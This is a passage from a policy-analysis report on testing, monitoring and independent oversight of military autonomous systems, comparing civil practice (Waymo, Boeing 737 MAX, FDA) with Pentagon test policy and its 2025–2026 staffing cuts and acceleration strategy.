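In the United States, a company can fix its vehicles first and file the recall afterwards. On December 11, 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an angle across two lanes, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. The software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move, and every car with that software could make the same mistake. Waymo began installing a fix nine days later and finished on January 12. In February 2024 it filed a recall of 444 cars, all of which already had the new software.

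Fast updates are a safety advantage, but a fix may not work. In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses. Austin's school district reported further violations after the company had updated its software.

### Releasing an update in stages

Companies often install an update on a small part of their fleet and watch for trouble before extending it to the rest. This limits the harm from a bad update, but a small first stage can reveal only frequent faults. If the army tries an update on two of its 20 trucks for a week, they will make 28 round trips. Even if nothing goes wrong, that rules out only a failure rate above about 10 per cent per trip.

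The army could learn more by first running the new recogniser in "shadow mode" on all 20 trucks. The old version would keep control while the new one analysed the same camera pictures, and each disagreement would be recorded. If the trucks pass 2,000 people a day, a week would give 14,000 comparisons without putting anyone at extra risk. Analysts could then check which version was right in each disagreement. They would miss any person whom both versions overlooked, and they would learn little about how the truck would drive with the new version.

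Commanders also need a quick way to return to the old software. The Department of Defense tells operational testers to support this, along with automatic alerts and early detection of changes in the data a system receives. Restoring the old version also restores its faults, so it suits cases where the update has made things worse.

### Safety performance indicators

Safety performance indicators are the measurements in service that UL 4600 calls for to check a safety case's claims. Suppose the truck's safety case claims that there will be no more than one close stop, which leaves less than two metres to spare, in every 400 round trips. The 20 trucks make 1,200 round trips in a 30-day month, so the army should expect at most three close stops. It will sometimes see four or five by chance, and has to decide how many should trigger an alarm. If close stops happen independently, the chances of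 an alarm in any one month are:

| Alarm threshold | Rate is as claimed (3 a month) | Rate has doubled | Rate has tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 close stops | 8% | 55% | 88% |
| 7 close stops | 3% | 39% | 79% |
| 8 close stops | 1% | 26% | 68% |

With a threshold of eight, the army would have a false alarm about once in seven years, but would take about four months on average to notice that the rate had doubled. With a threshold of six, it would have a false alarm about once a year and notice a doubling in about two months. Six seems the better choice, because an unnecessary investigation does much less harm than a soldier's death.

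The army should decide in advance what happens when an alarm goes off. It might limit the trucks to daylight and 20 km/h the same day, while engineers sort the close stops by software version, weather and vehicle. If nearly all involve the latest version, the army can go back to the previous one. If the stops cluster at dusk, the army can remove dusk from the operating domain. If more people are using the road, the engineers may need to count close stops per person passed instead of per trip.

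When none of these explanations fits, the army should treat the claim as false. The official who accepted the risk then has to decide again whether to accept it, using the measured rate. Raising the threshold just to stop the alarm would defeat the purpose of monitoring. A death or serious injury should trigger an investigation at once, whatever the count.

Indicators can also track what people do. If a truck's safety case relies on monthly brake inspections, a unit that inspects only 12 of its 20 trucks in a month has undermined that safety case, even if every brake still works.

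### GAO's comparison with leading companies

Frequent updates require frequent testing, but Pentagon programmes are generally slow. Major weapon programmes are expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the Pentagon's test policies with the practices of companies that develop complex products quickly.

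The auditors looked for four practices: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using digital twins (virtual copies that engineers update with data from the real product), and asking users for feedback throughout. They reviewed policies for the whole department and each service, visited three test organisations and examined documents from eight programmes, including the F-35 and the Ford-class aircraft carrier. They focused on binding policy because programmes can ignore guidance.

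They found parts of these practices in the rules for software and urgent purchases, but largely not in the rules for the programmes that account for most weapons spending. Officials from nearly half of the eight programmes had not asked testers for advice on their acquisition strategy, which sets out how a programme will buy and develop the system. Air Force testers described cases in which getting models and data from a contractor took an extra year of negotiation. Such a delay would be a serious problem for a force that needs to retest a recogniser every month.

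GAO made 13 recommendations. Twelve of them apply the same three changes to the department's own policy and to each service's:

| Change to test policy | Department-wide | Air Force | Army | Navy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers contribute to the acquisition strategy | Partly agreed | Agreed | Agreed | Partly agreed |
| Test plans use repeated cycles and digital twins | Partly agreed | Agreed | Agreed | Partly agreed |
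| Test plans include an agreement on regular user feedback | Partly agreed | Agreed | Agreed | Refused |

The department also agreed to the remaining recommendation, to require testers' input in its acquisition policy. The Navy rejected the recommendation on user feedback, saying its programmes already consult fleet operators about what to test. GAO replied that this was not a process for getting operators' views throughout testing. Even the accepted recommendations may change little, since the Air Force said existing policy was enough to satisfy two of those it accepted.

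The audit is good evidence of what the rules require, but it doesn't show that these practices make weapons safer. GAO chose the practices because they help companies deliver useful products quickly. The eight programmes were also illustrative examples, so the results may not apply to other programmes. Still, the recommendation to secure testers' access to models and data early seems right for learned components, whatever its effect on delivery speed.

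### The push for speed

In an AI strategy dated January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026) listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where it wants to eliminate "blockers". It set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law. The board cannot waive the statutory rule on operational testing before full-rate production, but its authority, read literally, could extend to the department's own manuals on testing AI.

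The strategy also calls for the department to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. By comparison, Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available on its top-secret cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). The strategy does not specify what testers must do within those 30 days. Neither does the operational test office's 2024 manual, because it excludes generative AI, the technology behind these models, until test procedures mature.

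The strategy includes some measurement. The Department of War wants to put AI into operators' hands, gather feedback within days, and send out updates faster than an enemy can adapt. This could be a useful way to monitor software that drafts reports, but it is a poor way to find out whether a driverless truck stops for people, because a failure could injure or kill someone.

The reason for the hurry is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That may be true in some cases, such as when an enemy has found a way to make every truck stop on an exposed bridge and each week spent testing a fix could cost lives. But it can't be true of every system, and a model that summarises documents does not need the same evidence as one that steers a vehicle or selects a target.

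In September, the Department of War took a more careful approach with *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a binding instruction from its chief information officer that covers nearly all military software outside early research and prototypes. It makes testing continuous instead of a final gate, and combines developmental and operational tests into one series. Operational testers must accept results from automated tests and data from systems in use if these are realistic enough. The instruction also keeps some independent checks, including periodic government cybersecurity tests.

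The instruction requires a human to review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, and developers remain accountable for code that AI writes. This code must also go through the same kinds of review and security testing as code written by people (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). For each system that uses AI, the responsible organisation must set performance benchmarks, confirm before deployment that the system meets them, and keep monitoring them in operation.

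These rules are close to civil practice, but human review works better for code than for retrained networks. A reviewer can read 200 changed lines of braking software, but would have to assess a retrained recogniser by examining its new training data and regression results. The Department of War also does not specify what an organisation must do when a system falls below its benchmark, and this required response is the most important part of a safety performance indicator.

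### Updating within days

A change plan agreed in peacetime could allow much of this speed while keeping proper testing. Suppose soldiers near the front receive a new camouflage net and the recogniser starts to mistake them for bushes. The plan would already set how much evidence is enough, so officials would not have to decide that under pressure. The contractor could spend two days collecting pictures and retraining the recogniser, then run the regression set overnight.

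Testers could complete 29 track runs with the new net in a little over seven hours. If the truck stopped every time, they would have ruled out a failure rate above 10 per cent. That is not good enough for normal use, but the plan could allow the trucks to run the new version at 20 km/h, where they can stop in less than seven metres. Testers could finish the other 270 runs in about three more days of continuous work, and then lift the speed limit. The plan would have to set an end date for the restricted version so that it didn't become permanent.

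A military plan would differ from a medical one in at least two ways. The FDA asks for a plan to list specific changes, but an army cannot list every net or decoy it will meet. It could approve a class of changes, such as new appearances of people on roads within the operating domain, and set fixed tests for the whole class. Someone would also have to check where the new pictures came from before the contractor used them, because an enemy may have placed dummies where the trucks would film them.

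The office that approves the plan should also be separate from the programme, because a programme manager who is behind schedule has a strong incentive to choose an easy pass mark. The FDA, by comparison, has no stake in whether a device sells.

### When the data does not come back

Monitoring transfers less well, because armies often cannot collect data from their products as civil companies usually can. Suppose the army receives logs from only 900 of the month's 1,200 trips, and these show two close stops, well below the alarm threshold of six. The enemy probably jammed the radio or destroyed the truck on the other 300 trips, and four close stops among them would have brought the total to the threshold.

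The army should therefore track the share of trips with complete logs as a separate indicator. If it falls below, say, 90 per cent, commanders should regard the claim about close stops as unsupported until they recover more data. Storing logs on board avoids losing data to jamming, but the logs can still be lost if the truck is lost.

A truck can measure how much room it had left when it stopped, but software that identifies targets often has no comparable measurement, because nobody may ever check what the target was. Engineers can still detect changes in the incoming pictures or a drop in the software's confidence scores. These signs justify a closer look, but they can't reveal the error rate, and a good enemy decoy may trigger neither sign. For such a system, the army can reliably monitor simpler claims, such as whether a weapon stayed within its permitted area and time. It would have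 to base any claim about correct identification on audited samples, and update the software much more cautiously than the truck's.

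## Independent oversight, incentives and safety culture

An alarm about close stops protects nobody unless someone limits the trucks or fixes them. Either step costs money and delays deliveries, and the people who must decide are often responsible for the budgets and schedules that would be hurt. Outside pressures can make it very expensive for civil companies to ignore a bad test result. Many of these pressures are weak or absent in defence, so the military depends more heavily on a few government offices. In 2025 it cut the most important of these offices by about two-thirds.

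### What makes a civil company act

Regulators have the most direct power. They can refuse to approve a product, order a recall or withdraw a permit, as California did with Cruise. A recall can also ruin a company. The airbag maker Takata went bankrupt in 2017 after faulty inflators led to the largest car recall in US history.

Lawsuits add a second cost. In most US states, a company must pay for the harm its defective product causes even if the company was not careless. In August 2025, a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash in which a car using the company's Autopilot software killed a woman standing beside a parked vehicle. Tesla said it would appeal. Lawsuits can also uncover evidence, because the people suing can demand internal documents and test data.

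Insurers charge more for products that cause more claims, and some run their own tests. In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, began running crash tests in which only the front corner of a car hit a barrier. Only three of the first 11 cars did well. IIHS published the results, and car makers strengthened their later models even though no law required them to.

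Customers can also buy from someone else. Airlines cancelled hundreds of orders for the Boeing 737 MAX after two of them crashed.

These pressures prevent harm only if a company anticipates them. Suppose a $1 million fix removes a one-in-ten chance of a fatal crash. If the company expects such a crash to cost it $20 million in damages and lost sales, the fix avoids a loss of $2 million on average and is worth paying for. A company that expects a fatal crash to cost it nothing has no financial reason to make the fix.

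### What a defence contractor faces

The maker of the supply truck would be much closer to that second position and would answer mainly to its customer. Federal vehicle safety standards exempt vehicles that a company builds to a military contract and sells directly to the armed forces. Military aircraft likewise do not need FAA approval.

US courts have also given contractors strong protection from lawsuits. In 1983, a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia, and its co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. In 1988, the Supreme Court ruled that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if three things are true:

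- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment met them;
- the contractor warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

A recogniser might not qualify for this protection, since nobody can write a full specification for it. A court could decide that "finds 95 per cent of people" is not a reasonably precise specification of a neural network. The warning condition usefully rewards a contractor for disclosing bad test results. But it covers only dangers the contractor knows about, so the contractor has some reason not to look for more.

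Companies that build military systems have further legal protection when those systems are used in combat. In July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the government and several companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis air defence system. A federal appeals court dismissed all the claims because US law bars suits over combat activities in wartime. The US government later paid Iranian victims' families $61.8 million in a settlement with Iran, but this gave the companies no reason to change their designs because the money wasn't theirs.

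| Pressure | Civil company | Defence contractor | Military service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Can block a product or force a recall | Mostly answers to the buyer | Largely approves its own equipment |
| Lawsuits | Pays for defects | Often protected | Troops can rarely sue |
| Insurers | Charge more for risky products | Limited, since the government often bears the risk | None, since the government covers its own losses |
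| Recalls | Usually pays for the repair | Depends on the contract | Loses the use of its equipment |
| Customers | Can go elsewhere | One main buyer, often with few other suppliers | Troops use what they are given |

Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly deceives the government to get paid, for example by hiding bad test results, can owe three times the loss, and an employee who reports the deception can receive a share of the money recovered. The Pentagon can also refuse delivery. In July 2023, it stopped accepting new F-35 fighters because their upgraded software was not ready. It resumed deliveries a year later, while the software was still unfit for combat, but withheld about $5 million per aircraft.

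Withholding part of the contractor's payment is probably the best substitute for liability. The army could withhold 10 per cent of the price of each supply truck until the fleet has driven for a year with no more close stops than the safety case allows. Someone other than the contractor or the programme office would have to count the close stops.

The military services have their own reasons to care about safety, since they lose people and equipment in accidents. In November 2023, an Osprey aircraft crashed off Japan and killed eight airmen, and the US military grounded every Osprey for three months. But a service that finds a fault before any accident must weigh fixing it against a delivery date and a budget, and there may be no outside body that can force it to wait.

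### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing faced all of the civil pressures and still sold a dangerous aircraft, the 737 MAX. One crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward. This made the nose rise too easily in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS contained no learned components. It relied on a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

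In both crashes, the sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was far too high, and MCAS pushed it down. The pilots could raise it again with switches on their control columns, but five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed it down again. The crews also had to deal with several false warnings from the same bad sensor.

Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". It assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. US guidance let engineers assume a response within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and described the result as catastrophic. A House of Representatives committee later found that Boeing had not told the FAA about this. The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests of unintended activation had not included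 the false warnings that a failed sensor would set off.

The rating mattered because aviation rules do not allow a single failure to have a catastrophic effect. If Boeing had given the hazard the highest rating, it could not have relied on one sensor.

The FAA's independent check was also weak. The FAA does not have enough engineers to examine every part of an airliner, so US law lets it authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve much of the design on its behalf. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the people who decided on pilot training did not. An international panel of regulators concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge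 Boeing's work independently.

The employees who approved designs for the FAA worked for Boeing. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents reported undue pressure. Airlines added to the pressure because they wanted to avoid the cost of simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed any. A more alarming description of MCAS could have triggered that discount.

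After the crashes, regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months in the United States and for longer in some other countries. Boeing lost about $20 billion, and its chief executive lost his job. Boeing also agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The redesigned software compares both sensors and activates only once each time the angle becomes too high. Boeing could have included these features from the start for a tiny fraction of what it lost.

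Military programmes can make the same mistakes. Under MIL-STD-882E, a contractor can reduce the checking its software needs by assuming that an operator will catch errors, just as Boeing assumed that pilots would. Testers should measure how long operators take to catch errors amid the alarms and distractions they would face in service. The government will also find it hard to avoid delegating checks to the contractor, which will nearly always know more about its model. The government therefore needs enough experts to decide which parts it should check itself, and a rule that the contractor must tell all of them when the design changes.

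### What safety executives advise

Some Boeing staff had doubts about MCAS before the first crash, so safety depends on attitudes inside an organisation as well as on outside pressure. Safety specialists call these attitudes "safety culture": how much people at every level value safety, and how willing they are to report problems and learn from them. After a series of helicopter and other aircraft crashes, the Pentagon asked CNA how large companies maintain such a culture.

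Sutton, Wolfanger and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons on Safety Culture from Private-Sector Safety Executives*, approached about 50 companies in eight sectors, including airlines, chemicals, energy and shipping. Senior safety executives at 21 of them answered a set of questions about practices, measurements, policies and money. The main findings were:

- The top safety executive should be no more than two levels below the head of the company.
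- Senior managers should receive safety training and regular safety figures.
- Companies should reward employees who report incidents and hazards.
- They need both internal and external audits, and must track each problem until someone has fixed it.
- They should watch early signs of trouble, such as near misses, work stoppages and missed training, as well as injuries.

The companies were less advanced in their use of data, collecting plenty but not often using it to predict accidents. They also had no separate safety budget, because executives could get money for a safety problem when they needed it. CNA made no recommendation on budgeting because the Pentagon's funding works differently. A programme manager who discovers in March that the recogniser needs $3 million of extra testing may have to take the money from something else or wait for the next budget.

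The study lists two limits, the lack of a baseline for comparison and the scant information it found on how well private-sector safety programmes work. The choice of companies adds to the problem, because CNA found them through its own business contacts or picked sites that the federal workplace safety agency had already recognised as excellent. If badly run companies also hold safety meetings and reward reports, these practices do not explain the difference between them and the companies in the study. The study is best read as informed advice from experienced managers.

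Much of the advice also concerns workplace injuries, which are a poor guide to whether a complex system is safe. On the day the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers, managers were visiting to praise the crew for seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work for a day. Similarly, a contractor's factory may have few injuries while the trucks it builds fail to stop for people.

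### Cuts to the operational test office

The operational test office is the Pentagon's nearest equivalent to an independent safety regulator, although it has no veto. Congress created it in 1983, after rifles jammed in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. Its director reports to the secretary of defense and to Congress, which easily satisfies CNA's advice on rank. That rank did not stop Secretary Pete Hegseth from ordering the office to shrink in May 2025.

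A June 2026 letter from GAO shows how many civilian posts the office had in each area:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) cites a higher starting figure from GAO of 126 authorised posts, 106 of them filled. The office lost about two-thirds of its civilian posts by the lower count, or about three-quarters by the higher one, and has since recovered only some of them. The land warfare team, which would presumably oversee a driverless supply truck, has fared worst and now has about a quarter of its former posts.

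The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, but each civilian post in GAO's table now covers nearly four programmes, up from about three. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, including some in unfamiliar fields. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract.

In his memo, Hegseth gave efficiency as the reason for the changes. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) quotes a later speech in which Hegseth defended the wider policy: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Delays can lead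 to deaths, but a fault that testers miss is also an operational risk, because it may first be discovered by soldiers using the weapon.

Only some of the programmes left the list because of the cuts. Others had finished testing, merged or ended, or the office had decided that it no longer needed to oversee them. GAO also acknowledged that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. It reported a greater risk of undocumented faults but, as Military Times notes, did not identify a fielded weapon with a fault that testers had missed. This is only mildly reassuring a year after the cuts, because faults that nobody has looked for can take years to appear.

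Critics on the Senate and House armed services committees replied in an August letter to Hegseth, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). They wrote that the department had still not produced any analysis to justify the cuts, and asked for the evidence behind the $300 million. They also worried about the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast route for developing and fielding new equipment. Congress had given the office $10.6 million to oversee more of these programmes, but by February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of about 110. Some of its staff feared that the services would use the fast route to avoid testing. The members added that the department had not carried out any of GAO's 13 recommendations from December 2025 on updating its test policies.

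The public will now find it harder to follow the office's work as well. By the end of July 2026, the department had removed the links to the office's unclassified annual reports from its website. The files were still there in mid-August, according to POGO, a watchdog group that has republished them. The department called the removal a "proactive measure" to protect operational security. An enemy could learn something from a list of a weapon's weaknesses, but the office had already prepared these versions for the public, and the law requires an unclassified report. The reports have been online for years, so foreign intelligence services will have copies. Removing the links hides little from them and makes the reports harder for taxpayers and smaller allies to find.

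### Ten AI projects

The Pentagon has a separate set of offices for what it calls "responsible AI", its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. A 2021 memo set out six tenets, which cover matters such as oversight, testing and monitoring. For a report published in October 2026, GAO asked officials at ten parts of the department about one AI project each. The projects included software that identifies targets and software that processes surveillance. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the results:

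- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations.
- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

The six projects that identified risks are not necessarily a bad sign, because their teams had at least looked for them. It would help to know what the other four did. The answers about monitoring are more worrying, because a learned component can get worse when its surroundings change. However, some of the projects were at an early stage, and most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets.

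Ten projects are also too few to give a good estimate for the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. Even if GAO had picked the ten at random, three out of ten would be consistent with anything from about 7 to 65 per cent of all projects.

Project teams can ignore the tenets without breaking a rule, because the memo is not a binding instruction. Officials told GAO that they wanted more help from people who understood the guidance, but there are few such people. According to GAO, the responsible AI division had only three of its ten posts filled in February and is unlikely to fill the rest. The council that coordinates the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still has no charter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials from four parts of the department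 said the council could have helped with problems they ran into during that gap.

The central AI office has lost rank too. Its chief used to report to the deputy secretary of defense, but since August 2025 has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, whose job includes developing new technology. The meaning of "responsible AI" has also shifted, with the department's January 2026 strategy connecting the term with using models whose suppliers do not restrict lawful military uses. Meeting that condition does not show whether a model works, though it may be a reasonable demand to make of a supplier.

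GAO recommended that the AI office define the council's duties and meeting schedule and address the staff shortage. The department agreed, but had done neither by October 22. GAO cannot compel the department to act, and has asked Congress to consider ordering it to carry out earlier recommendations on AI.

### What the 2027 defence bill changes

Congress has begun to respond. The negotiated text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a section on the operational test office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. The final wording may differ, but the House committee's June version, which Bill Sponsor reproduces, would require the office to have enough deputies to supervise its work, all from the Senior Executive Service, the top rank of civil servants. The reorganisation had abolished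 the office's deputy posts at that rank, whose holders had roughly the same standing as two-star generals.

Senior deputies would make it harder for a service to dismiss the office's questions. But the June version of that section lets the secretary decide how many staff the office has, with no minimum, and does not require the office to oversee fast-track programmes. Congress had already told the secretary, in the 2026 defence act, to request enough money for the office to do its job.

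In the June version of the bill, the new "test and evaluation repository" is a directory of places where the department could run tests, so it will not solve the problem of access to test data either. GAO had raised the need for a government-owned store of test results, so that the office would not lose access again when a contract stops.

A House Armed Services subcommittee's draft text for *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would also have the department set rules on testing, approval and oversight for AI that recommends or strongly influences decisions to use force. The rules would cover software that proposes targets, which probably falls outside Directive 3000.09 today. Someone would still have to enforce them and run the incident repository that Congress has considered.

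Congress could strengthen the test office without giving it a veto by copying a rule from civil transport. The NTSB cannot order anyone to follow its safety recommendations, but the secretary of transportation must reply in writing within 90 days to each one addressed to the department and explain any refusal. Under a similar rule, if the army fielded the supply truck after the test office had found that it did not reliably stop for people at dusk in rain, a senior official would have to sign a statement explaining why. Congress would receive the statement, classified if necessary, and the official's name would be on record if the truck later killed someone.

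## Where the comparison with civil industry fails

An official who signs a statement overruling the test office needs evidence to put in it, and civil methods can't always supply that evidence. Most civil methods assume that nobody is trying to make the product fail, that its makers never want it to hurt anyone, that waiting for more tests does little harm, and that the product has a stated purpose. Some military systems violate one of these assumptions, and a few violate all four.

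### Enemies who adapt

Fog does not become more common because a truck drives badly in it. But an enemy who finds a trick that stops the truck will use it again. Suppose the supply truck fails on 1 per cent of missions in the conditions that testers tried. The enemy then finds a countermeasure that makes it fail on 80 per cent of missions, and manages to use it on one mission in ten. The overall failure rate is now

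0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 80% = 8.9%

which is nearly nine times what the tests suggested. Improving the truck's ordinary performance would barely help:

| Change | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 8.9% |
| Engineers halve the failure rate in ordinary conditions | 8.5% |
| Engineers cut the failure rate under the countermeasure to 20% | 2.9% |
| The enemy uses the countermeasure on half of all missions | 40.5% |

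This weakens statistical testing and service records more than it weakens any other civil method. More runs of the same kind would only make the 1 per cent figure more precise.

Security engineers start by asking who might attack the system, what the attackers want, what they can see or touch, and how much effort they can put in. Then they close any openings the system does not need and limit what an intruder could do after getting in.

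Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, argues that engineers should analyse safety and security together, because the loss is the same whatever caused it. An operator might launch a missile by mistake or because an intruder tricked them, and one design can prevent both. Her example is the Stuxnet worm, which made the controller of Iran's nuclear centrifuges treat them as spinning too slowly, so it kept speeding them up and they wore out early. Analysts using STPA already look for commands that result from a false picture of the situation, so they can add deliberate causes to the accidental ones.

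Leveson also wants designers to assume that an enemy will get in and to make sure the intruder can do no harm. For the truck, this could mean a speed limiter and an emergency brake that no radio message can switch off. She reports that the approach did much better than existing methods in Air Force evaluations, though her only source for this is a dissertation.

In adversarial testing, people play the enemy and try to make the system fail. Like other stress tests, this does not show how often the system will fail in service, so the testers should record how long they took to beat it, what inside knowledge they needed, how badly it failed and how quickly engineers could fix it. If eight people fail to stop the truck in a month, the army knows only that eight people with those skills need more than a month.

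Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, points out that the Pentagon's procedures for operational testing and for AI security are separate, so a system could pass its operational tests, including tests with unfamiliar inputs, and still be vulnerable to deliberate attack. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, would make adversarial testing compulsory for every AI programme. Testers would look for corrupted training data, inputs that mislead the model, theft of the model, and tampering with parts from suppliers.

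This seems right, but it will not fix everything the testers find. Courtney cites the US standards agency NIST, which says that attacks on machine learning are currently more numerous and more powerful than the defences. The army will sometimes learn of a weakness that nobody can repair. It must then restrict where it uses the system, or be ready to change it quickly.

### Systems built to cause harm

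A civil hazard list can start with "the product injures someone", but a weapon may injure people when it works as intended. A safe weapon must instead be one that harms only lawful targets, and a sensor may not be able to distinguish them. A soldier who surrenders, or is too badly wounded to fight, is no longer a lawful target but may look much the same on camera. The law of war also allows some incidental harm to civilians if it is not excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The hazard is therefore any harm beyond what a commander has lawfully approved.

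A feature that makes a weapon more effective can also create a hazard. Leveson describes a Navy pilot who, in a planned test, aimed at the aircraft ahead and tried to fire a dummy missile. The software could substitute a better-placed missile for the one the pilot had chosen. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target, so the software fired a live missile instead.

Hazard analysis can still handle weapons if the analysts state when each command is dangerous. In 2005, the US Missile Defense Agency used STPA to look for ways its interceptors might launch by accident. Leveson gives examples from a fictional version of the system, in which a "fire enable" command prepares the launcher. That command is correct when a missile is approaching and dangerous when none is. The analysts found several ways in which it could go wrong:

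- Operators could switch off every rule for discarding old radar tracks. One mistaken order could then enable a launch when there was nothing to shoot at.
- Just after someone connected a live launcher, the control computer could send it a command intended for a simulator.
- The computer might enable a launch and then cancel it because the target was friendly. The two messages travelled on different channels, so the cancellation could arrive first.

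In the first two cases, every part worked as its designers intended. All three cases involve a launch without a legitimate target, which is the easier kind of error to define. It is harder to specify when a weapon should hold fire because civilians are near a real target.

Safe states are also more complicated. A weapon in storage has a clear one, which is to stay unarmed. Designers of US nuclear bombs achieved this with what Leveson calls isolation, incompatibility and inoperability. They shielded the critical parts from stray electricity, required an arming signal that an accident would be very unlikely to imitate, and made sure that essential parts would stop working in a fire before the shielding failed. None of this needed software. Once a weapon is in use, the obvious fallback can itself be dangerous:

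| System | Obvious fallback | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Missile interceptor | Do not launch | A real missile is on its way |
| Munition in flight | Break off the attack | It runs out of fuel over a village |
| Drone swarm | Return to its unit | The enemy follows it back |

Designers therefore need a fallback for each stage of a mission, such as an empty area where the munition can crash. They also need to turn the commander's approval into limits that a run-time monitor can check.

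Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives an example of why this is difficult. Under Directive 3000.09, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time it arrives. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may now hunt them one by one.

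At 30 km/h, the tanks could be anywhere within 10 kilometres after 20 minutes, an area of about 314 square kilometres that may also contain other vehicles. After five minutes, the area would be only about 20 square kilometres. The commander's approval could therefore expire after a few minutes, and the swarm would have to ask again or break off. The swarm can enforce that limit with a clock and a map, but it can't use them to confirm that a tank inside the area belongs to the original formation.

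### When waiting also kills

If an aviation regulator delays a new airliner, people keep flying on the old ones. Some patients may die waiting for a new treatment, so medical regulators sometimes approve one early. Commanders in a war must decide much more often whether to use a system early because people may die waiting for it.

Suppose 40 drones attack a base each month. The current defences stop half of them, and one soldier dies for every five drones that get through, so four soldiers die each month. A new gun with a learned recogniser would stop 80 per cent of the drones and cut the deaths to 1.6. Even if the gun also shot down friendly aircraft often enough to kill an average of 0.5 people a month, total deaths would still fall to 2.1. At a base that nobody attacks, the same gun might still shoot down friendly aircraft and would save no one.

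The risk matrix and fixed limits, such as one failure in a billion flight hours, help little here because they leave out the deaths caused by waiting. However, the commander will not know the figure of 0.5 until someone tests the gun. If the true figure is three, the gun kills more people than it saves, even during the attacks.

The army could deal with this by writing down the expected harm from fielding and from waiting, with the uncertainty in each, and having a named officer sign a temporary approval. When the Pentagon waives its autonomous weapons review for urgent military need, it must already give Congress the reason and the expected duration within 30 days. But it need not notify Congress again if the waiver lasts longer than expected. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) recommends closing this gap.

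### The case for speed

Hegseth would apply wartime reasoning much more widely. The Department of War's January 2026 strategy describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and tells officials to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". In a speech at SpaceX that month, quoted by NPR, Hegseth called it unacceptable that the department worked on "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years".

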